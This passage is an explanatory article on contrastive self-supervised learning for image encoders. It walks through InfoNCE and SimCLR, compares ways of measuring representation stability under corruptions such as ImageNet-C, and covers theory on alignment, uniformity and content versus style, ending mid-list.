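# Contrastive training and the robustness of learned representations to noisy inputs

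## What does contrastive training do, and what is it said to offer against noisy inputs?

Contrastive training teaches a neural network, called an encoder, to represent its inputs without using labels. The encoder turns an input such as a photograph into a vector, a list of numbers called the input's representation, or embedding. Other software can then use the vector instead of the pixels, for example a small classifier that sorts photographs or a search tool that finds similar ones. During training, the encoder receives randomly altered copies of many inputs, and an optimiser adjusts its weights until copies of the same input get similar vectors and copies of different inputs get dissimilar ones. If some of the alterations make a photograph blurry or grainy, the encoder is trained to give the altered copy nearly the same vector as the clean one. This is why contrastive training is said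 to yield representations that change little when the input is noisy.

The claim that contrastive training helps against noise is about as old as the modern form of the method. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) trained encoders to pick the true continuation of a signal from a set of false ones. They expected such an encoder to keep what distant parts of the signal share and to drop noise that is local to one part. They offered this as an intuition behind the design, not as a finding.

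### One image through a training step

The usual example is SimCLR, a method for images that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. The training software makes two copies of each photograph in a batch and applies random alterations, called augmentations, to each copy. The altered copies are called views. If the photograph shows a dog, one view might be a reddish close-up of the head and the other a blurred grey crop of the body. These two views form a positive pair, and either of them forms a negative pair with a view of any other photograph in the batch. A batch of N photographs therefore gives 2N views, and each view has one positive partner and 2(N−1) negatives.

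The encoder turns each view into a representation, typically 2,048 numbers long. A small second network, the projection head, compresses this representation into a shorter vector z, and the loss compares the z vectors. After training, engineers discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

The loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord and his co-authors named. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives the form now in general use, with one positive, K negatives and cosine similarity. For a single view i in a SimCLR batch it reads:

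$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s(z_i, z_{i^+})/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(s(z_i, z_a)/\tau)}$$

Here z_i is the vector of the anchor view and z_{i⁺} is the vector of its positive partner. The function s is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The temperature τ is a positive constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the fraction. The sum runs over every view in the batch except the anchor, including the positive. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct partner when choosing among these views, and the loss is the ordinary classification loss for that choice.

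Suppose the batch holds three photographs, of a dog, a car and a tree, and τ is 0.5. With made-up similarities, the sum for the first dog view comes out like this:

| Compared with the first dog view | s | s/τ | exp(s/τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second dog view (positive) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 6.05 |
| First car view | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.82 |
| Second car view | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.22 |
| First tree view | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
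| Second tree view | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.67 |
| Sum | | | 10.76 |

The fraction is 6.05/10.76, or 0.56, and the loss is −log 0.56 = 0.58 (natural logarithm). If heavy grain in the second dog view shifts its vector enough to lower the similarity from 0.9 to 0.4, the loss rises to 1.14. The optimiser can reduce the loss by changing the weights so that grain moves the vector less, which is how training encourages stability. At a lower temperature, the loss is close to zero once the positive's similarity is well above those of the negatives. At τ = 0.1, the same two cases give losses of 0.003 and 0.36.

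The negatives also raise the loss for an encoder that gives every photograph the same vector. This encoder matches the two dog views perfectly, but because every similarity is 1, the fraction is 1/5 and the loss is 1.61, which is higher than the loss with the grain.

The loss is computed on the projection z, which is discarded after training. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether noise had been added to an image. A classifier given z was right 59.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, while one given the encoder's output was right 99.5% of the time. The encoder's output, which is the representation used afterwards, therefore still carries a clear trace of the noise. That trace may be small, since a classifier can detect a slight shift if it is consistent, but the claim that the encoder discards the noise is too strong even for the standard method.

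### What counts as contrastive

Several other methods match views without negative pairs. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of them, BYOL, in which one network learns to predict the output of a second network that receives a different view of the same image. The second network is not trained directly; its weights are a slow running average of the first one's. A constant output would satisfy this objective completely, but training did not lead to that solution. Grill's team offered a hypothesis about why but did not prove it. Their method was motivated by an experiment in which a network trained to predict the outputs of a fixed, random network reached 18.8% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, while the random network itself reached 1.4%.

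*VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) directly rules out a constant encoder by penalizing any coordinate of the vector that varies too little across the batch. Its loss also penalizes the distance between two views of an image and pairs of coordinates that vary together.

In *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) used labels to choose the positives. Every image of the same class in the batch counts as a positive, and the loss averages over all of them. They reported better accuracy than ordinary supervised training, both on standard tests and on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with standard corruptions. The gain on ImageNet-C supports using a contrastive loss, but it isn't evidence for learning without labels, since the method relies on them.

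CLIP, from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), pairs each image with its caption and trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. In a batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true matches and lowers that of the N²−N false ones, according to *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023). The caption takes the place of the second view. Captions rarely mention grain, so there is still some pressure on the image encoder to ignore it, but that pressure comes from how people write captions rather than from augmentations an engineer chose.

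Researchers define "contrastive" differently. Bardes and colleagues use it only for losses that push different images apart. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022), one of the main empirical comparisons, applies it to SimCLR and MoCo, which use such losses, and also to BYOL, SimSiam, DINO, Barlow Twins and SwAV. A better name for the whole group is joint-embedding methods, because they all match the representations of different views of an input. Reconstruction methods instead restore the original input from an altered copy.

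The loose usage has some justification, since *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (2022) shows that the two kinds of objective are closely related, and equivalent under limited assumptions. In practice they can still behave differently. Grill and colleagues found that BYOL lost far less accuracy than SimCLR when random cropping was the only augmentation. They called BYOL "more robust" for this reason, using the word in yet another sense, which concerns the training recipe and not noisy inputs. A result for DINO or CLIP is therefore only indirect evidence about negative pairs.

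### Four meanings of "robust to noise"

In its discussion of contrastive methods, the survey *Self-supervised Learning* (2020) credits self-supervised networks in a single sentence with robustness to adversarial examples, wrong labels and common input corruptions, citing one study. These properties are easy to conflate, but an encoder can have one without the others.

"Noisy inputs" usually means corrupted test inputs. Researchers train an encoder on clean photographs, test it on blurred, grainy or darkened ones, and measure how much accuracy it loses. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* found that joint-embedding encoders generally lost less accuracy than supervised encoders.

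The same comparison also included encoders pretrained on corrupted data, such as the data a cheap microscope or a bad microphone would produce. The joint-embedding methods lost more performance than supervised training when pixel intensities were altered or patches were shuffled, but less when the mix of classes was skewed or the images were synthetic. Someone who applies the test-time result to a noisy training set could therefore be wrong about which method is more robust.

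Another claim concerns noise present in every input, such as the background of a photograph or the batch effects in a biological measurement. These features vary a lot between inputs but are irrelevant to the task. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) models an input as a few informative components, with random noise in all the rest, and derives the conditions under which a linear encoder recovers the informative ones. When the noise is strong, these conditions are weaker for joint-embedding methods than for reconstruction methods. Supervised learning has an advantage over both, because with enough data it can overcome badly chosen augmentations. The two self-supervised families need augmentations that vary the input in a way similar enough to the noise, however large the dataset.

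What counts as a noise feature also depends on the task. A speaker's voice is a nuisance when transcribing speech but useful for identifying the speaker. Linear classifiers that van den Oord and colleagues trained on their speech representation identified the speaker, out of 251, with 97.4% accuracy and the speech sound, out of 41, with 64.6%. The voice stays the same throughout a recording, so an encoder that learns what the parts of a recording share is likely to keep it.

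Finally, an adversary may choose the perturbation, searching for a change to a particular image, usually too small for a person to see, that makes the model fail. An encoder could pass thousands of random-grain tests, which show how it behaves in typical directions, and still have a direction in which a tiny change greatly alters its output. An attack searches for the worst such direction, so good results on blur and grain are weak evidence of robustness to attacks.

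There is good evidence that contrastive pretraining makes classifiers more robust to wrong labels, but it doesn't bear on noisy inputs, because the images are clean and the mistakes are in the labels that the classifier learns from later. *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise* (Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) reports that, with 80% of labels wrong, SimCLR pretraining raised accuracy on the small-image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by an average of 27.18 and 15.58 percentage points respectively. *Pre-Train To Gain* (Szczeinca, Pellegrino and Fieguth, 2025) reports that, at the same noise level, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 27.28% to 57.16% with SimCLR, and to 51.12% with Barlow Twins, which uses no negatives. Pretraining with DINO and with the reconstruction method MAE also helped on satellite images with up to 40% wrong labels. The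 benefit seems to come from learning the features before any bad label can influence them.

### Why a stable representation proves little

Adding grain to a set of photographs may barely change the vectors an encoder produces for them. The hoped-for explanation is that the encoder filters out the grain but still represents what each photograph shows, such as a dog.

An encoder trained to ignore noise may also ignore the content of the image. *Variance-Covariance Regularization Improves Representation Learning* (2023) points out that a network trained only for invariance to augmentations can end up producing the same representation for every input. Such a network would get the best possible score on a test that measures only stability. This complete collapse is easy to spot, but partial collapse is harder to detect. For example, an encoder that separates indoor from outdoor scenes and little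 else would be very stable under grain but useless for telling dog breeds apart. Stability figures therefore need to be reported alongside accuracy figures.

Theory suggests that some loss of detail is inherent in contrastive training. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, study a variant of the contrastive loss that leaves out negatives from the anchor's own class. They prove that the ordinary loss is close to this variant when there are many classes. At the variant's optimum, all views of all images in a class share a single point. The representation is then perfectly stable across views, but it cannot distinguish one dog from another. The proof treats each training view's vector as freely adjustable, so it describes where training pushes those views but does not cover kinds of noise that were not among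 them.

The remaining possibility is that the encoder is stable because it was trained on the same noise. Gaussian blur is one of BYOL's standard augmentations, so testing such an encoder on blur partly tests whether training worked. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* used gamma distortion, which remaps pixel brightness, because the usual augmentations do not include it. An experiment by Van Assel and colleagues shows how prior exposure can help. VICReg's representations of heavily fogged CIFAR-10 images separated the classes poorly, and adding mild fog to the augmentations made the classes easier to tell apart. This is useful to an engineer who expects fog, but it gives no reason to expect the same encoder to cope with snow. With SimCLR or VICReg, one can check the list of augmentations for a given kind of noise. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-caption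 pairs from the internet, and no such list exists for the blur and grain already in those images.

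## How is the stability of a representation measured?

Researchers measure stability either by comparing an encoder's vectors for clean and corrupted inputs or by counting the mistakes of a classifier that uses those vectors. The same encoder can appear stable by one measure and unstable by the other. Different ways of summarising the classifier's mistakes can also lead to opposite conclusions.

### Distance between clean and corrupted representations

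The most direct measure needs no labels. A researcher takes n photographs, makes a corrupted copy x̃ of each photograph x, runs both through the encoder f and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs:

$$I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(f(x_i), f(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

The corresponding distance is 1 − I. A collapsed encoder gets a perfect I of 1, so the figure means little until one knows how similar the vectors of unrelated images are. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, computed this baseline, U, by pairing the ordinary view of one object with an altered view of another. They then rescaled I:

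$$\tilde{I} = \frac{I - U}{1 - U}$$

The adjusted value is 1 if the alteration changes nothing, and 0 if an altered object is no closer to its own original than to other objects. Suppose one encoder has I = 0.95 and U = 0.90, and another has I = 0.80 and U = 0.20. The first looks more stable, but the adjusted values are 0.50 and 0.75. (Complete collapse makes the formula 0/0, so U is worth reporting in its own right.)

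The choice of pairs for the baseline matters too. In Biscione and Bowers's experiments, networks trained only on unaltered objects gave those objects clearly different representations, but represented a car rotated by 90° much like a horse rotated by 5°. A baseline computed only from clean images would not have shown this similarity. *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2020) makes a similar correction for single units of a network, dividing a unit's response rate on altered views of a class by its overall response rate.

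*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) shows that accuracy can fall sharply while similarity stays fairly high. It tests classifiers that turn CLIP's vector into scores for human-readable concepts and then predict a label from those scores. On a bird-species dataset at the highest corruption severity, the cosine similarity between clean and corrupted CLIP vectors was still about 0.73, but accuracy fell from 75–78% to 16–29%. One plausible reason is that photographs of different birds already resemble one another. If two different birds had a similarity of 0.6, the adjusted value would be only 0.33, and a shift that looks small overall could exceed the difference between two species.

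Cosine similarity also ignores the length of a vector. If blur halved the length of every vector without changing its direction, the cosine would stay at 1 while the Euclidean (straight-line) distance became large. Networks can therefore rank differently under the two measures. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) compared two supervised networks with SimCLR and DINO on mirrored photographs. SimCLR was the most invariant by either measure, but DINO's rank relative to the supervised networks depended on the measure. *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (2021) reports cosine similarity alongside Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to shifts in directions where the vectors normally vary little.

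A different approach compares the layout of a whole set of images. Let X hold the clean vectors, one row per image, and X̃ the corrupted ones, with the mean of each column subtracted. Linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,\tilde{X}) = \frac{\lVert \tilde{X}^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert \tilde{X}^{\top}\tilde{X} \rVert_F}$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised* (2022) uses CKA to compare augmented with unaugmented images. The value is near 1 if images that were close together before the corruption are still close together after it. Rotating or uniformly rescaling all the corrupted vectors does not alter it, and neither does shifting them all by the same amount. A classifier fitted to the clean vectors could fail badly after such a rotation, so a CKA of 1 does not guarantee that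 anything downstream still works.

Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, paired CKA with a check for collapse. They simulated seven kinds of scanner artifact in brain scans and passed the results through five pretrained encoders. Their check, RankMe, estimates how many directions the vectors effectively occupy. It takes the singular values σ of the matrix of vectors, which measure the spread along each direction, and computes

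$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

In many conditions CKA fell substantially while RankMe barely changed, so the artifacts rearranged the scans' representations relative to one another without compressing them. The artifacts that most disturbed the encoders only partly overlapped with those that most disturbed a separate tumour-segmentation model.

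Measured stability also depends on the layer. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021) found that SimCLR's invariance to its training augmentations occurs mostly in the projection head and the last few layers of the encoder. Measuring similarity at the projection head would therefore overstate the encoder's stability.

### Probe accuracy, and what the probe learned from

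Most studies therefore also measure accuracy, which requires labels and a classifier. A probe is a simple classifier c that works on the output of a frozen encoder. A linear probe learns one weighted sum of the coordinates per class. A nearest-neighbour probe (kNN) learns nothing; it lets the reference images with the closest vectors vote on the label. Accuracy on corrupted images is the share that the probe gets right:

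$$\mathrm{Acc}(f,c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[c(f(\tilde{x}_i)) = y_i\big]$$

where y is the true label and the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

The meaning of a probe's accuracy on corrupted images depends on which images it was trained on. If the probe was trained on clean images, its accuracy measures how often the vectors of corrupted images stay on the correct side of boundaries learned from clean ones. This matches the situation of a deployed system that encounters unexpected noise. Training the probe on corrupted images instead tests whether the vectors still contain the class in a form that a simple classifier can find, even if the corruption has moved it.

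Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, separated the two effects. Write c_i for a probe trained on ordinary data and c_o for one trained on shifted data, with the same subscripts on Acc for the test data. The total loss of accuracy then splits into a part due to the probe, b, and a part due to the encoder, s:

$$b = \mathrm{Acc}_o(f,c_o) - \mathrm{Acc}_o(f,c_i), \qquad s = \mathrm{Acc}_i(f,c_i) - \mathrm{Acc}_o(f,c_o)$$

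One of their tests was Camelyon17, in which the task is to decide whether a patch of tissue contains breast cancer and the shifted data come from a different hospital. Their published figures imply these accuracies for SimCLR and for a variational autoencoder (VAE), a reconstruction method:

| Encoder | Ordinary data, ordinary probe | Shifted data, ordinary probe | Shifted data, shifted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
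| SimCLR | 93.1% | 84.4% | 92.7% |
| VAE | 88.6% | 49.1% | 88.1% |

The encoders have nearly equal s, at 0.4 and 0.5 points. With the ordinary probe, though, the VAE does no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. Its vectors still contain the answer, but extracting it requires labelled patches from the new hospital. Shi and colleagues recommend the retrained probe as the standard test of a representation, and it is the better one for that purpose, but it is a poor guide to how an encoder will perform when first used at the new hospital. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) reports both numbers for this reason, treating the retrained version as a test of whether useful information survives.

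Training the probe on corrupted data can also make an unchanged encoder look stable. Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026), in *Cracks in Embeddings*, froze four chest X-ray encoders and placed a small trainable network and a classifier on top of each. When these additions were trained on clean images, attacks and corruptions lowered cosine similarity to as little as 0.33. They were then trained on both clean and perturbed images, with a penalty for any difference between the two outputs, and similarity rose above 0.97 in nearly every case. Disease classification improved for most of the models, so the method is useful, but the new similarity describes the added network rather than the encoder. The test also used the same types of perturbation as the training.

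With a kNN probe, the same choice applies to the reference images. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* fixes one distortion, such as a particular reshuffling of image tiles, and applies it to "the entire dataset". This suggests that shuffled test images were matched against equally shuffled references, which is a milder test than matching them against clean ones. Mixing differently processed images in the reference set causes another problem. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) found that encoders systematically record how a photograph was processed, even when the difference is invisible to the eye, and that these traces help or hurt predictions depending on how they line up with the labels. If most of the cat photos in a reference set were heavily compressed, a compressed photo of a dog might receive votes for "cat".

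### Relative accuracy drop

To compare encoders that start from different accuracies, many studies divide the accuracy lost by the clean accuracy:

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}$$

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% gives a Δ of 25%. Some papers report the share of accuracy retained, which is 1 − Δ.

Dividing by accuracy on clean inputs does not make encoders fully comparable, partly because it does not account for correct guesses. With ten equally common classes, random answers are right 10% of the time. Δ is 50% both for an encoder that falls from 20% to 10%, which is no better than chance, and for one that falls from 90% to 45%, which is still far better than chance.

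A small drop in performance can also result from performance that was low to begin with. On satellite images from different continents, Shi and colleagues found that autoencoders lost an average of 5.0 points by their measure s, compared with 37.7 for supervised training. But the supervised encoder was still more accurate on the shifted images, with 35.6% accuracy in the worst-performing region compared with 22.8% for the autoencoders.

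### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

Results also depend on which corruptions a researcher picks. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, fixed a common list by building ImageNet-C from the ImageNet validation photographs. It has 15 algorithmically generated corruptions in four groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
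| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each comes at five severities, from barely visible to nearly unrecognisable, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set.

Fog at severity 3 may be much harder than brightness at severity 3, so a plain average would mix easy and hard tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early image classifier. With E for the error rate at severity s under corruption c, the corruption error of a model f is

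$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, usually as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. A model can get a low mCE just by being accurate in general, so there is a relative version that first subtracts the clean error from each term:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

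ResNet-50, a much more accurate network than AlexNet, had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. It made fewer mistakes on corrupted images, but corruption raised its error rate slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks.

That conclusion depends on counting the loss in percentage points. AlexNet's clean error is 43.5% and ResNet-50's is 23.9%. Suppose that some corruption raised them to 80% and 62% (invented figures, but consistent with the published scores). ResNet-50's error would have risen by 38.1 points and AlexNet's by 36.5, giving ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of 104%. In terms of Δ, however, ResNet-50 would have lost 50% of its accuracy and AlexNet 65%. AlexNet therefore looks more stable when the loss is measured relative to AlexNet's, and ResNet-50 when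 it is measured relative to each network's own clean accuracy.

An average over 15 corruptions can also hide a specific weakness. SqueezeNet, a compact network, had an mCE of 104.4%, close to AlexNet's, but its corruption error on JPEG compression was 134%. Scores from different papers may not be directly comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C.

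The benchmark's rules discourage training on its corruptions and require researchers to disclose it if they do. Researchers can instead tune a method on four additional corruptions, including Gaussian blur and speckle noise. But the rules allow ordinary augmentations, some of which resemble the test corruptions. Later benchmarks offer a partial check on this overlap. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) lists ImageNet-C̄, whose corruptions look different from the original ones, and ImageNet-3DCC, which uses the 3D geometry of a scene to make effects such as fog more realistic.

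Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured the stability of predictions without checking whether they were correct. Their second dataset, ImageNet-P, consists of short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame, and the flip probability is the share of steps at which the predicted class changes. For ResNet-18 it was 15.6% when the image gradually changed size. A classifier that always answered "dog" would score a perfect zero, so flip probability, like raw cosine similarity, does not distinguish a robust model from one that ignores its input.

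### MAE and DINO on CIFAR-10

Results for two image encoders show how much the choice of measure matters. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* tested DINO, a joint-embedding method, and MAE, a reconstruction method, with a kNN probe on CIFAR-10 under six distortions. Two of these change the image's gamma, either to 0.2, which brightens it, or to 2.5, which darkens it. The other four cut the image into a grid of tiles, then rearrange either the tiles or the pixels inside each tile.

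| Test images | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.68% | 77.06% |
| Gamma 0.2 | 92.85% | 71.00% |
| Gamma 2.5 | 94.65% | 72.04% |
| Tiles rearranged, 4×4 grid | 77.99% | 61.25% |
| Tiles rearranged, 8×8 grid | 64.63% | 55.06% |
| Pixels rearranged in tiles, 4×4 grid | 60.79% | 53.31% |
| Pixels rearranged in tiles, 8×8 grid | 68.04% | 56.99% |
| Mean of the six distortions | 76.49% | 61.61% |

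DINO's relative drop is (96.68 − 76.49)/96.68, or 20.9%. MAE's is (77.06 − 61.61)/77.06, which the paper gives as 20.0%. By this measure MAE is slightly more robust. Yet DINO is more accurate in every row, by almost 15 points on average, so it is the better choice for classifying distorted images.

The measures from ImageNet-C differ even more. With MAE replacing AlexNet as the baseline and the six distortions pooled, DINO makes 23.5 errors for every 38.4 that MAE makes. This gives DINO a corruption error of 61%, far better than MAE's. On the same data, its relative corruption error is 20.19/15.45, or 131%, which is far worse than MAE's.

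MAE's advantage in Δ comes entirely from the three harshest distortions. DINO loses a smaller share of its accuracy than MAE under both gamma settings and the milder rearrangement of tiles. As the distortions destroy more of the image, the two encoders' accuracies converge, so the one that started higher necessarily loses more. Subtracting 10 points from every accuracy to allow for guessing removes most of the remaining difference, with drops of 23.3% for DINO and 23.0% for MAE. According to the paper, Δ can become unreliable when clean accuracies differ too much, and the gap here, almost 20 points, is surely too large.

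### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Clean accuracy is therefore the first thing to match between models. Where that is impossible, researchers can adjust for it statistically. *Geometric Stability* (2026) did so across 170 models per dataset, because models with high clean scores can drop further under corruption. It found no consistent link between a model's robustness to corruption and the internal consistency of its representations on clean images, meaning whether different subsets of coordinates lead to the same analysis. Another such adjustment, effective robustness, compares a model's accuracy on shifted data with what its standard accuracy predicts.

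Architecture alone can change the scores substantially. In tests by Hendrycks and Dietterich, replacing ResNet-50 with DenseNet-121 lowered relative mCE from 105.0% to 92.8%, although DenseNet-121 was less accurate on clean images. Both networks were trained on clean ImageNet with labels. If a contrastive DenseNet beat a supervised ResNet by a similar margin, that would not be evidence that contrastive training improves robustness.

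Differences in pretraining data can make a comparison misleading in the same way. The five brain-scan encoders that Mielcarz and colleagues tested differ in objective, architecture, scan type and amount of training data, which ranges from 7,800 to 5.24 million images. 3DINO, the most stable, learned by matching views, but so did BrainIAC, which was highly sensitive to several artifacts. The comparison is therefore useful to a hospital choosing among these models, but it doesn't establish which objective to train with. Test images may also have been in the training data, and memorisation scores are designed to detect whether an encoder's behaviour depends on that.

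Augmentations need the closest attention because they usually differ between contrastive and supervised recipes. Standard contrastive recipes vary brightness and contrast and often add blur, while ImageNet-C tests brightness, contrast and four kinds of blur. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) found that even rare exposure helps: as it reduced the proportion of impulse noise in the training augmentations, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the proportion was almost zero. The benefit may not extend to other corruptions, since Biscione and Bowers found that training on one transformation did not help with the others, except that brightness and contrast helped each other. A supervised baseline should therefore use the same augmentations as the contrastive encoder, and results should be reported separately for each corruption.

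Training length is harder to match. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* tested two published versions of MoCo-v2, and their average drops differed by 2.9 points, more than the gap between many pairs of methods. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) avoided the problem by using the recipe of MoCo v3, a later version of that method, and replacing only the loss before testing on ImageNet-C. When only one of the compared networks is trained with labels, equal training time tends to produce unequal clean accuracy. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* made clean accuracies roughly equal in some of its CIFAR-10 experiments by training the supervised network for 30 passes over the data, most of the joint-embedding encoders for 200 and DINO for 600.

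## Why would contrastive training make an encoder ignore noise?

The contrastive loss rewards an encoder for matching two views of the same input, so whether the encoder ignores noise depends on whether the noise helps with the matching. Suppose the training images are handwritten digits, and the software adds faint watermarks drawn at random from 1,024 patterns. If it draws a new watermark for every view, the pattern on one view of a 7 doesn't help the encoder find the other view. If it puts the same watermark on both views of an image, the pattern identifies the matching view almost every time.

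A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Take a batch of 100 images, ten of each digit, so that each view has 199 candidates for its partner. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore differences in handwriting and assume a temperature so low that only the candidates with the highest similarity count. If the partner is among them, the loss is the logarithm of their number. Averaged over random batches, the losses are:

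| What the encoder represents | New watermark for each view | Same watermark on both views |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Digit only | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Watermark only | above 5.29 | 0.10 |
| Digit and watermark | above 2.94 | 0.01 |

When each view gets a new watermark, the best encoder represents the digit and drops the watermark. Keeping the watermark would raise the loss, because it moves the two views of an image apart and carries no information about which candidate is the partner. If the two views share a watermark, an encoder that represents only the watermark is close to the minimum loss, and learning the digit too would lower the loss by only 0.09. Grain that an augmentation adds separately to each view behaves like a watermark that is new for each view.

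### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, split the loss into a part that removes differences between views and a part that preserves differences between inputs. They consider encoders f whose output vectors all have length 1 and therefore lie on a sphere. Alignment is the average distance between the two views x and y of a positive pair, raised to some positive power α:

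$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{pos}}\, \lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^{\alpha}$$

Uniformity measures how evenly the vectors of unrelated inputs spread over the sphere, with t a positive constant:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim \text{data}}\, e^{-t\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2}$$

Lower is better for both. Wang and Isola proved that, as the number of negatives M grows, the contrastive loss minus log M approaches

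$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{pos}}\big[f(x)^{\top}f(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^-)^{\top}f(x)/\tau}\Big]$$

The first term is lowest exactly when the encoder gives both views of every input the same vector. The second is lowest when the vectors cover the sphere evenly, provided some encoder can achieve this. The gap between the real loss and this limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√M, where M is the number of negatives, so raising M from 256 to 65,536 makes the bound on the gap 16 times smaller.

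In the watermark example, alignment makes the encoder discard a watermark that differs between views. Uniformity keeps it from discarding everything else too, because the encoder needs some differences between images to spread them out. Wang and Isola also trained encoders directly on these two quantities, without the contrastive loss, and the resulting representations did as well or better on later tasks. The two quantities therefore seem to capture most of what the loss does.

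Alignment and uniformity don't determine which differences the encoder uses to spread images out, and alignment covers only the kinds of variation that occur within positive pairs. The two goals also conflict on any finite dataset, because perfect alignment reduces N photographs to at most N points, which cannot cover a sphere. The theorem concerns the best of all possible functions, which may not be the one a deep network reaches in training. Whether uniformity itself is associated with robustness is an empirical question, which *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* examined in an experiment.

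Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, point out that alignment and uniformity do not fully explain how the representation arranges different classes, and that most theories that try to explain it rest on restrictive assumptions. A common assumption is that the two views are independent once the class is known, which would mean that two crops of one dog photograph have no more in common than crops of two different dogs.

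### Augmentations that change only "style"

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, avoid that assumption. They suppose that a fixed process renders each image from a list of hidden variables. Some of these variables, the content, are always the same in both views. The others, the style, may change. In the first watermark case the digit is content and the watermark is style.

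The theorem closest to contrastive practice uses an encoder f whose output has as many coordinates as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1. The encoder minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(\tilde{x})\rVert^2 - H(f(x))$$

where x and x̃ are the two views and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the outputs are. The first term is alignment, and the entropy plays the part of uniformity. The contrastive loss approximates this objective when there are many negatives. Three conditions apply:

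- The rendering process is smooth and reversible, so the image determines every hidden variable.
- Essentially every combination of hidden variables can occur.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and the changes can include any small shift from its current value.

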